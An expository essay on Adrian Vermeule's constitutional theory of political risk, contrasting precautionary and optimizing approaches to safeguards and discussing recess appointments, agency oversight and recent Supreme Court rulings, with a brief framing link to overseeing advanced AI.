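# Vermeule's precautionary and optimizing constitutionalism, and the design of AI oversight

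## Constitutions as risk management, and the case for precaution

*The Constitution of Risk* (2013), by the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, is a book of constitutional theory about how tightly to bind government officials. Officials need power to do useful things but can use the same power to do harm. Anyone setting up a body to oversee advanced AI faces the same problem.

Vermeule makes two claims in the book. The first is that people who make constitutional rules are managing political risks, such as a coup, the oppression of a minority or everyday corruption. Other theorists say constitutions have other purposes, like constraining majorities or furthering equality and freedom. Vermeule accepts most of these purposes but thinks they compete. For example, courts that are insulated from elections may protect minorities better and serve democracy worse. Such tradeoffs can all be described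 in terms of risk. The second claim is that the best way to manage political risks is "optimizing constitutionalism", which means weighing all the relevant risks of action and inaction together, including any that a safeguard creates. Vermeule contrasts this with "precautionary constitutionalism", which means designing or reading constitutional rules mainly to prevent the worst abuses of power, with little regard to how likely they are or the downsides of preventing them.

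Vermeule is now better known for *Common Good Constitutionalism* (2022), a defence of strong government that draws on Thomas Aquinas and the natural law tradition. *Myths of Common Good Constitutionalism* (Casey and Vermeule, 2022) cites his earlier book on constitutional risk when it calls for a careful weighing of political risks, though it rejects arrangements that aim only to maximise the sum of individual utilities.

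### First-order and political risks

Most government policy deals with first-order risks, such as war, disease and dangerous products. Political risks, which Vermeule also calls second-order risks, arise from how people design institutions, divide power among them and choose officials. For example, a flood is a first-order risk, but the chance that a president will use it as a pretext to rule by decree is a political risk.

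Vermeule thinks it is an exaggeration to say that first-order risks come from nature and political risks from human scheming. Flood damage, for example, depends on the weather, but also on where people build and whether the government subsidizes them to build there.

Vermeule uses "political risk" much more broadly than business writers, who mean the chance that a government seizes a firm's property or breaks a contract. His category also extends beyond written constitutions. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on the subject, Vermeule (2012) included foundational statutes such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make rules. He also counted judges as rulemakers, because a judge who settles the meaning of a vague clause is in effect writing a rule.

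All these people have poor theories of what institutions do in the long run. The harms they worry about may never happen but would be grave if they did, and guarding against one harm may make another worse. Regulators of drugs and power plants face the same difficulty and have long argued over how much precaution it calls for.

### From regulation to constitutions

In its strongest form, a precautionary principle requires regulators to reject a new technology or policy until its proponents show that it is safe. Under drug licensing, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until it has passed stringent safety tests. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, quoted in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Precautionary Principle*, places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The journalist Ron Suskind attributed an extreme version to Vice President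 Dick Cheney, in which a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty.

Many supporters of the principle mean something milder. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), found no universally accepted definition and reported that most experts do not think the principle calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof. France's constitution contains a moderate version, which requires the authorities to assess the risk and take temporary, proportionate measures where damage to the environment may be serious and irreversible.

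Vermeule argues in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, the book's first chapter, that constitutional debate had its own precautionary principles long before regulators did. Applied to a grant of power instead of the new drug, the principle is that no power should be granted until someone shows that officials will not abuse it. Chief Justice John Marshall described this attitude in an 1807 volume of his biography of George Washington. He wrote that the Antifederalists, who opposed the US Constitution in the ratification debates of 1787 and 1788, considered the possibility that officials might abuse a power "a conclusive argument against its being bestowed".

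Some people apply this reasoning to a whole constitution. St. George Tucker, an early commentator, wanted judges to read every federal power as strictly as the text would bear wherever the rights of a state or of the people were in question. Others apply it to individual rules. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court required the police to tell suspects their rights before questioning them in custody if prosecutors were to use their statements as evidence. The Court thought suspects would have too little protection if trial courts only decided afterwards, case by case, whether they had spoken voluntarily.

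Vermeule sorts constitutional precautions along four dimensions: scope, weight, timing and justification. Scope is the set of political risks a precaution covers, such as self-dealing by officials, dictatorship, oppression by a majority or biased judging. Weight is how strong a reason must be to override the precaution. A weak precaution only breaks ties, while almost nothing overrides a strong one. Timing is how early the rule applies and how distant the threat may be. Justification is the reason for acting in advance instead of waiting for an abuse and then punishing or correcting it.

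The American rule on judges with a financial stake in a case is easy to place on each dimension. Its scope is narrow because it covers a single source of bias. Its weight is heavy because even a possible stake can disqualify the judge. It applies before the judge decides anything. Its justification is that a losing party could seldom prove afterwards that the money had changed the result.

Both sides of a political dispute can argue from precaution. Marshall had mocked the Antifederalists' habit of mind, but he reasoned in much the same way in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), which denied the states any power to tax a federal bank because "the power to tax involves the power to destroy". Fear of the worst case also doesn't always settle a constitution's design, because people who share the same fear can want opposite rules. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, Edmund Randolph opposed a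 single president as "the foetus of monarchy", and James Wilson replied that a single president would be the best safeguard against tyranny.

### The case at its strongest

Vermeule later rejects precaution as a general approach to constitutions, but he grants that it isn't based on a simple mistake and tries to make the strongest case for it.

Its starkest statement comes from "Brutus", an Antifederalist pamphleteer whom Vermeule identifies as Robert Yates. In *Brutus 8* (January 1788), Brutus took it as an axiom that "the people should never authorise their rulers to do any thing" that would injure the people if done. Vermeule compares the axiom to maximin, the decision-theory rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. The comparison fits the axiom better than it fits Brutus's reasoning as a whole. In the next paragraph, Brutus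 turns to powers that generally do harm and seldom do good, and appeals to experience of how often standing armies have destroyed a people's liberty. Someone who weighs probabilities could accept the form of this argument, since it relies on frequency.

David Hume had given a subtler version more than forty years earlier in *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He endorsed the maxim that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except private interest. He admitted that this is false as a description of people but defended it as a rule for politics. He argued that people are less honest in public life than in private, because honour restrains them less when they act as a group and their own party is sure to approve. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest sways most of its members, the whole body acts as if none of them were honest.

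Three of the beliefs that Vermeule finds beneath the precautionary tradition concern what happens to power after it is granted. The most familiar is that officials who can abuse a power will do so, because they want power and what comes with it. This is surely too strong as stated, but the precautionary case requires only that some officials will abuse the power and that nobody can tell in advance which ones.

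The same suspicion extends to institutions. On this view, a legislature, court or agency will expand its power at the others' expense whenever it can. Hume supplies a counterexample in the same essay. He thought the House of Commons could have taken over the rest of the British government, since it alone granted money, but that its members' private interests held it back, because the Crown had so many offices to give them. He then criticized the opposition party for refusing to ask how much Crown influence was proper and for denying that there could ever be too little. Hume was not planning only for the worst case here, so he is an awkward source for the precautionary tradition.

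The remaining belief is that once a political risk materializes, it may be too late to do anything about it. Someone who seizes power can abolish the courts and elections that would have punished the seizure, or keep them as a sham. Vermeule gives an example from Plutarch. After the Romans overthrew the Tarquin kings, the consul Publicola made it lawful to kill, without trial, anyone who sought to become a tyrant, provided the killer could then prove the victim's guilt. The reason was that a tyrant who had succeeded would be too powerful to put on trial. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman similarly worries that American courts step in too late to check a president.

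This last belief seems the best of the three because it requires no dark view of human nature. A bad official can replace an honest one, and if the bad one can do permanent damage, a long record of good behaviour is little reassurance. The belief also explains why precautionary designers want safeguards that are redundant and robust, meaning that there are several, so no single one has to catch every abuse, and that the officials they restrain cannot easily dismantle them. Clear rules make safeguards more robust because citizens and other institutions can see when someone has broken them.

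### A worked example

An invented example shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose the founders of an agency can give its head broad discretion or tight limits, and the head may turn out to be honest or a knave. The numbers measure benefit or harm to the public.

| | Honest official | Knave |
|---|---|---|
| Broad discretion | +10 | −20 |
| Tight limits | +2 | −1 |

A designer who follows maximin looks only at the worst outcome in each row, compares −20 with −1, and chooses the limits.

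A designer who follows expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the chance of a knave is 10%, broad discretion is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, much more than tight limits, which are worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. If the chance of a knave is *p*, discretion is worth 10 − 30*p* and the limits are worth 2 − 3*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 8/27, or about 30%. Above that point the limits have the higher expected value, so a sufficiently distrustful designer would choose them without using maximin.

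Risk aversion can also lead a designer to choose tight limits. Vermeule points out that advice to avoid the "worst-case scenario" may mean either maximin or using probabilities while giving bad outcomes extra weight. If the designer in the example counts every loss double, they switch to tight limits at about 17%.

The comparison also depends heavily on whether anyone can correct an abuse in time. If a court could remove a knave early enough to limit the damage under broad discretion to −5, discretion would have the higher expected value as long as the chance of a knave was below two thirds. Much of the precautionary case therefore rests on the claim that remedies come too late.

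All of these calculations require a value for *p*, which the designer may not have. Decision theorists speak of "risk" when the chooser can attach probabilities to the outcomes, and of "uncertainty" when the chooser can list the outcomes but could only guess at their probabilities. The founders of a new office often face uncertainty, because the office has no track record and some of its future officials are still children. If the founders can say only that the chance of a knave is between 5% and 60%, discretion has the higher expected value at the bottom of the range and tight limits have it at the top. Picking a number in the middle would not add any knowledge. Maximin lets the founders choose without a probability. Tight limits score 8 points lower than discretion if the official is honest and 19 points higher if the official is a knave, and the result is no worse than −1 in either case.

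Some Bayesian statisticians deny that genuine uncertainty ever arises because, they argue, one can always get a decision maker to state some probability, even for an event that will happen only once. Critics reply that the stated figure can change with the method of asking, which suggests that in some cases it contains little information about the world. Vermeule tries to stay out of this dispute but admits to believing that genuine uncertainty sometimes exists, so he cannot dismiss maximin as a mathematical error.

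Maximin can still mean giving up large benefits. If the benefit of an honest official with broad discretion rose from +10 to +1,000, a designer who follows maximin would choose the tight limits anyway. The choice also depends on estimating the worst cases correctly. The −1 in the table is right only if an agency under tight limits never fails at anything important. If the limits could leave a country unable to stop an epidemic, the worst outcome in that row might be −30, and the same designer would then choose broad discretion.

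## Four arguments against safeguards, and the rule Vermeule puts in their place

A safeguard can do harm, as when tight limits leave a country unable to stop an epidemic. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, the second chapter of his book, Vermeule sorts the case against constitutional safeguards into four arguments. He adapts three of them from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) catalogued the stock arguments against political reform. The futility argument is that a safeguard will not work. The jeopardy argument is that it will increase other risks too much. The perversity argument is that it will increase the very risk it targets. Vermeule adds a fourth, that a safeguard may be unnecessary because a court can deal with each abuse after it happens.

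An argument can fit one of these labels and still be wrong. Vermeule says he is studying how people argue about constitutional rules, and that a rule may be good even if the precautionary argument for it fails.

### Hamilton on standing armies

Many Antifederalists wanted the Constitution to ban a federal army in peacetime, because they feared that a ruler would use it against the people. Alexander Hamilton opposed the ban in *The Federalist*, the essays that he, James Madison and John Jay published to defend the proposed Constitution. He used all three arguments that Hirschman later named.

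Hamilton thought a ban would be futile whatever its wording. If the ban had an exception for war or rebellion, the government could raise troops against a danger it expected and keep them as long as it thought any danger remained. If it had none, the government would break it as soon as an invasion or rebellion threatened. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had raised troops to deal with unrest at home, which Hamilton took to show "how unequal parchment provisions are to a struggle with public necessity".

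Hamilton's jeopardy argument was that a country that could not prepare for war in peacetime would leave its property exposed to foreign invaders. The ban may work perfectly well against domestic tyranny, on this argument, but the harm from invasion would outweigh that benefit. The argument becomes one of perversity once Hamilton adds that invaders would also take away the people's liberty, which the ban was supposed to protect.

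He made a longer perversity argument in *Federalist* 8 against a different precaution, rejecting the Constitution altogether. Without a union, he thought, the states would become armed rivals. Each would keep its own army, and constant preparation for war would strengthen their executives until the states came to resemble monarchies. Rejecting the Constitution for fear of a standing army would therefore produce several of them.

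The futility and jeopardy arguments conflict here, because a ban that the government would break at the first threat would not leave the country defenceless for long. Hamilton could still offer them as alternatives by arguing that the ban is dangerous if the government obeys it and useless if it doesn't.

Historical evidence bears on only a little of this. The framers allowed peacetime armies but forbade Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Vermeule notes that standing armies did not become a regular feature of federal government until after the Civil War, and he infers that a ban was at least unnecessary. His account is slightly imprecise, because the country kept a small regular army long before then, but that army never seized power. Nobody can observe whether a ban would have collapsed or invited an invasion, and Vermeule does not claim that Hamilton was right.

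### Safeguards that give way or cost too much

The futility argument, as Vermeule puts it, is that a safeguard is useless if the people it restrains have an incentive to ignore it and nobody else has an incentive to enforce it.

His best evidence comes from the courts. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may not ban speech to preserve public order unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Ten years later, a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing instructions for building a hydrogen bomb, although no one had plausibly shown that the magazine intended to cause such lawbreaking. Vermeule also finds that judges in wartime or emergencies often read unclear statutes as clearly authorizing the president's actions. The judges know how little they understand the danger, and they fear the consequences of ruling against the president.

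These decisions are evidence for the futility argument, but they show only that safeguards tend to give way under severe pressure. A rule that fails in a crisis can still protect people the rest of the time. It may also be possible to design safeguards that hold. Madison's remedy was to give officials a personal interest in defending the powers of their own offices, so that ambitious officials would restrain one another.

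Criminal trials illustrate the jeopardy argument. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt protects innocent defendants, but it also frees some guilty ones, who may go on to hurt other people. Courts sometimes relax the standard when releasing the wrong person looks especially harmful. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), four Supreme Court justices thought the government could require a detainee to disprove its evidence that he was an enemy combatant. Nearly everyone would accept that some tradeoff of this kind exists, but people disagree about how large it is.

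The same example shows that whether an argument is about jeopardy or perversity depends on how one describes the target risk. If the target is wrongful conviction, this is a jeopardy argument, because crimes by people who were wrongly acquitted are a different risk. It becomes a perversity argument if the target is any loss of liberty by innocent people, since the victims of those crimes then count too.

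### How a safeguard might backfire

Perversity arguments are attractive when a value is considered too sacred to trade away openly. A critic can then oppose a liberty-protecting rule in the name of liberty. But these arguments need more support than the others, because the critic has to show that the safeguard sets off a reaction large enough to cancel out its direct effect.

One of Vermeule's examples is Bruce Ackerman's proposal for controlling emergency powers. Ackerman wanted the legislature to vote repeatedly on whether an emergency should continue, with a larger majority required each time (for example 60%, then 70%, then 80%). Vermeule had already attacked the plan in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006), arguing that Ackerman's own diagnosis of the problem ruled out his solution. In the book, he objects that legislators would know about the later votes. A legislator who is unsure whether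 to grant emergency powers might vote yes, trusting that they will soon lapse, but might hesitate without the scheme because the powers could last indefinitely.

Vermeule presents this as a possibility and offers no data. Even if the first grant became easier to obtain, total time under emergency rule could still fall, because each grant would be shorter. Suppose that under ordinary rules a legislature grants emergency powers in two crises out of ten, for five years each time, which makes ten years of emergency rule. If the escalating majorities led it to grant them in six crises out of ten, but for only six months each time, the total would fall to three years. The scheme would backfire only if the extra grants outweighed the shorter terms, or if a president could do lasting damage in the first few months.

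Another example is the reply to Hume's maxim that constitution makers should treat every official as a knave. The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1997 that "a constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues". Vermeule describes several ways this could happen. Penalties for selfish behaviour might weaken the social norms that already discourage it. They might also lead officials to think that selfish behaviour is common. Some would then copy what they took to be the majority, and others would stop behaving well because they did not want to be the only ones doing so.

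Even if nobody's character changed, the rules might affect who applies for the job. Public-spirited people may dislike working under constant suspicion and choose another career. Knaves may not mind the suspicion, so a constitution designed to guard against them could end up selecting them.

Vermeule calls this selection effect "merely one possible effect". He draws on economists' work about how people respond to sanctions, but gives no measurements of how monitoring affects the quality of officials. Monitoring should also deter knaves, because it reduces what they can steal. Whether it deters knaves or honest officials more probably depends on the type of monitoring. An honest official may hardly notice an annual audit but resent having to justify every phone call.

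Vermeule's evidence for other perversity claims is mixed. One claim is that separating the president from the legislature can produce so much gridlock that the public eventually welcomes a dictator. Some political scientists find support for this in Latin America, but José Antonio Cheibub replied that unstable countries were more likely to adopt presidential systems in the first place, which would explain the pattern even if the separation did not cause it. Another claim is that presidential term limits can encourage coups, because a leader who has to leave anyway has less reason to follow the rules. Vermeule cites research by Tom Ginsburg, James Melton and Zachary Elkins as suggesting a roughly one-in-eight chance that the limits make a coup by the president more likely. Term limits might be well worth having at those odds.

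### Remedies after the fact

The fourth argument accepts that the risk is real but favours dealing with abuses case by case. After *McCulloch v. Maryland*, courts extended the federal bank's protection from state taxes to private companies that did business with the federal government. In 1928 the Supreme Court struck down Mississippi's tax on oil sold to the US Coast Guard. In dissent, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied to Marshall that the power to tax is not the power to destroy "while this Court sits". He thought the Court could strike down any tax that actually threatened federal operations and leave the rest alone.

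The possibility of punishment afterwards also deters people, so the two approaches can look alike. Vermeule thinks the main difference is who has to prove what. Under a precautionary rule, a company that sells to the government need only show that the state has taxed it, whereas under Holmes's approach someone has to show that the tax has done harm, and a court has to examine the evidence.

Holmes's view later prevailed for contractors. The Court began to narrow their protection in 1937, and states can now generally tax them if the tax does not discriminate. States still may not tax the federal government itself without Congress's consent. Courts have treated other subjects differently. Justice Felix Frankfurter borrowed Holmes's phrase in 1952 to uphold an Illinois law against libelling racial and religious groups, but most lawyers no longer regard that decision as good law. In *Withrow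 v. Larkin* (1975), the Court allowed a medical board to investigate, prosecute and judge the same doctor. A doctor who suspects bias has to show it in the particular case, whereas a financial stake disqualifies a judge without further proof.

This record suggests that remedies after the fact can work for some abuses, but it leaves open the strongest precautionary worry, that they may come too late. Holmes could rely on the Court because a tax on oil, unlike a successful coup, could not stop it from sitting.

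### The optimizing rule

Vermeule's optimizing approach is what Hirschman called the "mature position", which includes the point that the worst does not always happen. Vermeule finds the same idea in Justice Joseph Story's 1833 commentaries on the Constitution. Story accepted that either having a standing army or lacking one could endanger the state. He concluded that the right course was "to check the undue exercise of the power, not to withhold it".

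Vermeule takes a formula for this from Jonathan Wiener, a scholar of risk regulation. A designer should choose the safeguard that maximizes

ΔTR − ΔCR

where ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risks. Suppose a country is choosing how tightly to limit an agency and can put all the expected harms on one scale. The numbers are invented.

| Limits on the agency | Reduction in target risk | Increase in countervailing risk | Net benefit |
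|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Moderate | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Strict | 10 | 8 | 2 |

A designer who thought only about abuse of power would choose the strict limits, because they prevent the most abuse. An optimizing designer would choose the moderate limits, because going from moderate to strict would add one point of protection but six points of harm elsewhere.

All four arguments fit into the formula. If a safeguard is futile, ΔTR is zero. If it is perverse, ΔTR is negative. If it fails because of jeopardy, ΔTR is positive but ΔCR is larger. The argument for remedies after the fact adds another row to the table, for an option that would reduce the target risk by a similar amount and increase the other risks less.

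### What the rule leaves open

The formula looks more exact than Vermeule intends. He says the mature position does not require cost-benefit analysis that puts a price on everything. The term also covers informal weighing, like the list of pros and cons Charles Darwin made before deciding whether to marry. A designer can count a violation of rights as a harm in itself, alongside effects on people's welfare, though there may be rights on both sides of the question.

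The rule also does not settle who should do the weighing. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders under Judge Learned Hand's test, which requires courts to weigh the gravity of a danger, discounted by its improbability, against the restriction on speech. This test is an optimizing one, but it assigns the weighing to judges. Vermeule thinks Congress might do it better, or that courts might decide subject to a legislative override. The choice depends on what each institution knows and what motivates its members, and the mature position does not specify either.

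A democracy may reject the best set of precautions even after identifying it, because people care about things besides risk. Vermeule objects only if they reject it in the mistaken belief that prudence requires them to. An optimizing designer may still adopt a strict precaution in a particular area if a fair look at all the risks supports it.

Vermeule admits that his rule may seem "thin or even banal", since hardly anyone is against weighing all the risks. He thinks its main use is to filter out one-sided arguments. People often write constitutions soon after a scandal or a dictatorship, when one kind of abuse is on everyone's mind and demands for protection against it keep growing. Someone who insists on hearing about the downsides of such protections can improve the debate without knowing the right answer. Vermeule also suggests, as "merely a possibility", that if several factions at a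 convention each fear a different danger, a few members who weigh all the risks might hold the deciding votes.

### The recess appointments case

Vermeule's main illustration is a dispute about how US presidents fill government posts. The president normally needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officials, but may fill vacancies temporarily during "the Recess of the Senate". The Senate's sessions usually last about a year, and it takes breaks both between and within them. In January 2012, during a break within a session, President Obama used this power to appoint three members of the National Labor Relations Board, which hears disputes between employers and unions. The Board then ruled against Noel Canning, a Pepsi distributor that had refused to sign a contract with a union. The company argued that the three appointments were invalid and that the five-member Board therefore lacked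 the three members it needed to act.

The federal appeals court in Washington agreed. In *Noel Canning v. National Labor Relations Board*, Chief Judge David Sentelle (2013) held that presidents may make recess appointments only during breaks between sessions, and only to posts that fall vacant during the same break. He relied mostly on the wording of the clause and on early history, since no president tried to make such an appointment within a session for about 80 years after ratification. But he also reasoned from the risk of abuse. If any break counted, a president could avoid the Senate by making appointments when it stopped for lunch. He wanted "high walls and clear distinctions" between the branches.

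Vermeule considers this a clear case of obsession with one risk, the growth of presidential power. The ruling might leave important posts empty and agencies that Congress had created unable to work. It also strengthened any minority of senators who wanted to block appointments, because at the time it took 60 of the 100 senators to end a filibuster and force a vote. The ruling might even be perverse, because if enough posts stayed empty for long enough, a frustrated public might let a president claim a much broader power to appoint officials without the Senate's consent.

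Some of this criticism is too strong. Eric Posner, in *Adrian Vermeule on The Constitution of Risk*, likewise wrote that the court had ignored the risk of unfilled offices, but Sentelle did discuss it. He answered that Congress could let members stay until their successors arrived, allow the Board to act with fewer members or provide for acting officials. He added that inefficiency would not entitle judges to change the Constitution's meaning. His answer may be inadequate, especially if Congress is deadlocked. He did not discuss the filibuster or the danger of a backlash, but the backlash was speculative, and in November 2013 the Senate majority relieved much of the pressure itself by ending the 60-vote requirement for most nominations.

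Vermeule offered two rules that he thought would manage the risks better. One would follow past practice and allow appointments in breaks of about ten days or more. The other would allow them in any break of more than three days, because the Constitution already forbids either house of Congress to adjourn for longer than that without the other's consent. Sentelle had rejected both because he thought a test based on a substantial break was too vague and saw no connection between the three-day rule and the clause on appointments. Vermeule replied that the three-day line was as clear as anyone could want and did less harm.

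In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held the three appointments invalid, but five justices rejected the appeals court's reasons. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that presidents may make recess appointments during breaks within a session, and to posts that were already vacant when the break began. A break of three days is too short, and one of more than three days but less than ten is "presumptively" too short, with a possible exception for something like a national catastrophe. Justice Antonin Scalia and three others would have allowed recess appointments only between sessions.

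The majority's rule is close to Vermeule's ten-day proposal and uses his three-day line as an absolute minimum. Breyer also compared risks. On posts that were already vacant, he conceded that either reading could have bad consequences but thought the narrow one would undermine the president's powers "more seriously and more often". But he also relied heavily on past practice, and the Supreme Court had found no appointment during a break of less than ten days within a session. So the decision shows that judges could find a workable rule between the extremes, but it is weaker evidence that weighing risks led them to it.

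The appointments failed over how to measure the break, which Vermeule's two rules did not address. He counted it as 20 days, long enough under either rule. But the Senate had been holding brief "pro forma" sessions every Tuesday and Friday, at which it planned to do no business. The majority held that these counted because the Senate could have done business at them, so the break had lasted only three days. The Senate can therefore prevent recess appointments by meeting for a few minutes twice a week. This protects its role in appointments, but senators could still keep a post empty for as long as they liked, which was the risk that had worried Vermeule.

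## How much abuse of power to accept, and whether anyone can tell

If safeguards have downsides, even a well-designed government will leave some abuse of power unprevented. Vermeule (2015), in *Optimal Abuse of Power*, applied this idea to the agencies that make and enforce most US federal rules. He argued that the law should accept some abuse by their officials when the downsides of preventing it would outweigh the benefits, rather than try to minimize abuse.

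Vermeule deliberately leaves "abuse" undefined. It may mean flagrant lawbreaking, or harmful decisions made out of bias, ignorance or self-interest. He thinks his argument works for either meaning, but some ill-informed decisions are much easier to tolerate than some lawbreaking.

### The cost of watching officials

Preventing every abuse would take a great many inspectors, prosecutors and judges, and Vermeule thinks this could cost a large share of national income. These people can also abuse their powers, so somebody has to watch them too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested arranging such guardians in a circle, so that each watches the next. Vermeule accepts this in principle but expects friction and delay. In his shorter version of the article, *The Administrative State and the Optimal Abuse of Power* in The Regulatory Review, he adds that such circles have proved unstable and gives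 the American system of checks and balances as an example.

Suppose abuse at an agency does 200 units of harm a year, and each inspector would halve whatever harm from abuse remains. Employing an inspector also adds 20 units of harm a year, counting salary, delay and the inspector's own abuses. The first inspector prevents 100 units of harm, the second 50, the third 25 and the fourth 12.5. Since 12.5 is less than 20, the optimum is to hire three inspectors and accept the remaining 25 units of harm from abuse.

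Hardly anyone would dispute this. It shows that the best amount of abuse is above zero, but a strict Antifederalist could agree and still think that amount is very low.

### Private power

Companies can abuse power too, for example by fixing prices. Vermeule puts the word "private" in quotation marks when he describes this abuse, because companies hold their power under rules of property and contract that judges made. A government too weak to abuse its own power may also be too weak to stop abuse by companies.

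He takes this argument from James Landis, a New Deal regulator who lectured on the subject in 1938. Landis thought courts would fail if they acted as umpires and waited for people to sue far richer companies. He wanted expert agencies that supervised an industry continuously. He saw no reason to divide an agency into separate branches, since nobody would run a business that way.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, works much as Landis recommended. It can make a rule, approve a complaint against a company for breaking it, and then judge the complaint. The danger is that commissioners will not want to admit that their own complaint was wrong. In *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), cement companies facing a price-fixing complaint argued that the Commission was biased. The Supreme Court let the Commission judge them anyway, reasoning that investigating the industry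 gave the commissioners useful expertise and that no other agency could act on the complaint if they had to step aside.

As a compromise, the Administrative Procedure Act only partly separates prosecuting from judging. In formal cases, an administrative law judge independent of the prosecuting staff hears the evidence first. But the commissioners can reverse that judge's decision, and the Act does not separate the two functions at their level. Vermeule doubts this is the best possible arrangement, but he sees it as an attempt to protect several values at once.

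The need to check private power supports Vermeule's case more strongly than the cost of inspectors does, because even free and perfect monitoring of officials would not stop companies from abusing their power. But it supports strong agencies more clearly than it supports letting agencies rule on complaints they bring themselves. No other agency could take up the complaint against the cement companies, but only because Congress had given such complaints to the FTC alone. The Justice Department could still sue the companies under antitrust law, as it did in 1945. For workplace safety, Congress later had the Labor Department inspect and prosecute while a separate commission hears the cases. Companies may also gain influence over the agency that supervises them, and a powerful agency could then make private abuse worse.

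### Speed

Vermeule's remaining argument is that the world now changes much faster than it did in the eighteenth century, while Congress cannot legislate much faster. Congress has more than 20,000 staff and about 200 committees and subcommittees, and he thinks it has grown about as far as it can, because a larger legislature is harder to coordinate. Agencies therefore deal with new problems under old laws, such as regulating carbon emissions under the Clean Air Act, which Congress wrote in the 1970s with other problems in mind.

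Giving officials more discretion lets them adopt good policies sooner but also lets them do more harm. Vermeule argues that the benefit grows as the pace of change rises, so society should accept more abuse of power. He thinks the right amount of abuse to accept was already higher in 1937 than in 1789.

One of his examples is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had tightened its rules on swearing in broadcasts. The Court held that the agency needed good reasons for the new policy but did not have to show that it was better than the old one. Vermeule admits that this can be an irrational way to choose. He reasons that if agencies had to make the comparison, companies could sue over it to delay every change. He also admits that the evidence for such delays is unclear and calls the problem "possibly imaginary".

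When conditions change rapidly, Congress is slow to fix outdated policies, but Congress and the courts are also slow to notice and correct the misuse of new powers. Faster change may therefore increase both the benefit of discretion and the harm from abusing it, and Vermeule gives no evidence that the benefit increases more than the harm.

### What later rulings changed

Some of the law that Vermeule described in 2015 has since changed. He relied on judges' deference to agencies, including a rule that judges should accept an agency's reading of its own regulations. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) narrowed that rule, and *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended similar deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court made it harder to use the Clean Air Act against carbon emissions. But Congress can still delegate broadly, and the Court rejected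 a major challenge to delegation in 2025.

Agencies can still prosecute and judge the same case, but *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limited this power by giving people accused of securities fraud the right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties.

The largest change came in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Since 1935, the Court had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without good cause. In 2025, President Trump fired two of them because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court held 6–3 that he could, because the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules, enforces them and judges cases.

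According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve. It left the position of administrative law judges unclear, although Vermeule's compromise relies on their independence to keep prosecuting and judging separate.

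These rulings weaken his claim that American law has been groping towards an optimal arrangement. They do not refute his three grounds for giving officials power, which do not depend on what the courts currently allow. But *Slaughter* does show that a court can remove a safeguard and leave in place the powers that Congress granted with it. Justice Neil Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers without protecting their members from dismissal. That protection is now gone, and Gorsuch expects that a president would veto any attempt to take the powers back. Congress could instead require larger majorities for an agency's decisions, but the Congressional Research Service warns that this might slow the agency down or stop it from acting.

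### Finding the optimum in small steps

The political theorist Jon Elster doubts that anyone can usually tell where the optimum lies. In *Securities Against Misrule* (2013), he argued that to find the best compromise between expertise and impartiality, a designer would need a theory of what counts as a good outcome and another of which institutions produce it. He thought such theories were generally unavailable. He allowed that some reforms, such as abolishing life tenure for judges, have benefits that clearly outweigh their drawbacks. But he saw no way to tell whether elections every three years are better than elections every four.

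Vermeule replies that these exceptions are all he needs. If people are sometimes confident that a reform does more good than harm, they must have some way to compare the two. A designer can then keep making small changes with a clear net benefit and stop when there are none left. He concedes that the designer may run out of information. The designer may also get stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse but a big one, like choosing officials by lot, would make them better.

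This reply shows that optimizing makes sense as an aim, but it also weakens the word "optimal". Suppose that in the inspector example, nobody knows more about the cost of an inspector than that it is between 10 and 30 units a year. The first two inspectors are clearly worth hiring, the third and fourth may or may not be, and the fifth clearly isn't. An agency that starts with no inspectors would stop at two and accept 50 units of harm. An agency that starts with six would dismiss two and accept 12.5. Both have followed Vermeule's method correctly, but the first is left with four times as much abuse as the second.

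Small steps also work best when people can reverse them. If Gorsuch is right about the veto, Congress cannot simply grant a power, see how it goes and take it back.

### Catastrophes on both sides

Rare disasters are especially hard to handle this way. The risk of a democracy collapsing into dictatorship may have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than a normal distribution would suggest. If the chance of collapse were 0.5% a year, a country would have about a 78% chance of getting through fifty years without one. A designer who went by visible results would usually see no problem and might keep removing safeguards.

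Vermeule grants in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that the worry about such disasters is compelling in the abstract, but he denies that it favours safeguards, because safeguards can have fat tails too. His example is the claim that gridlock between separated branches could lead to dictatorship. If dictatorship can follow with or without safeguards, maximin gives no guidance, because the worst outcome is the same.

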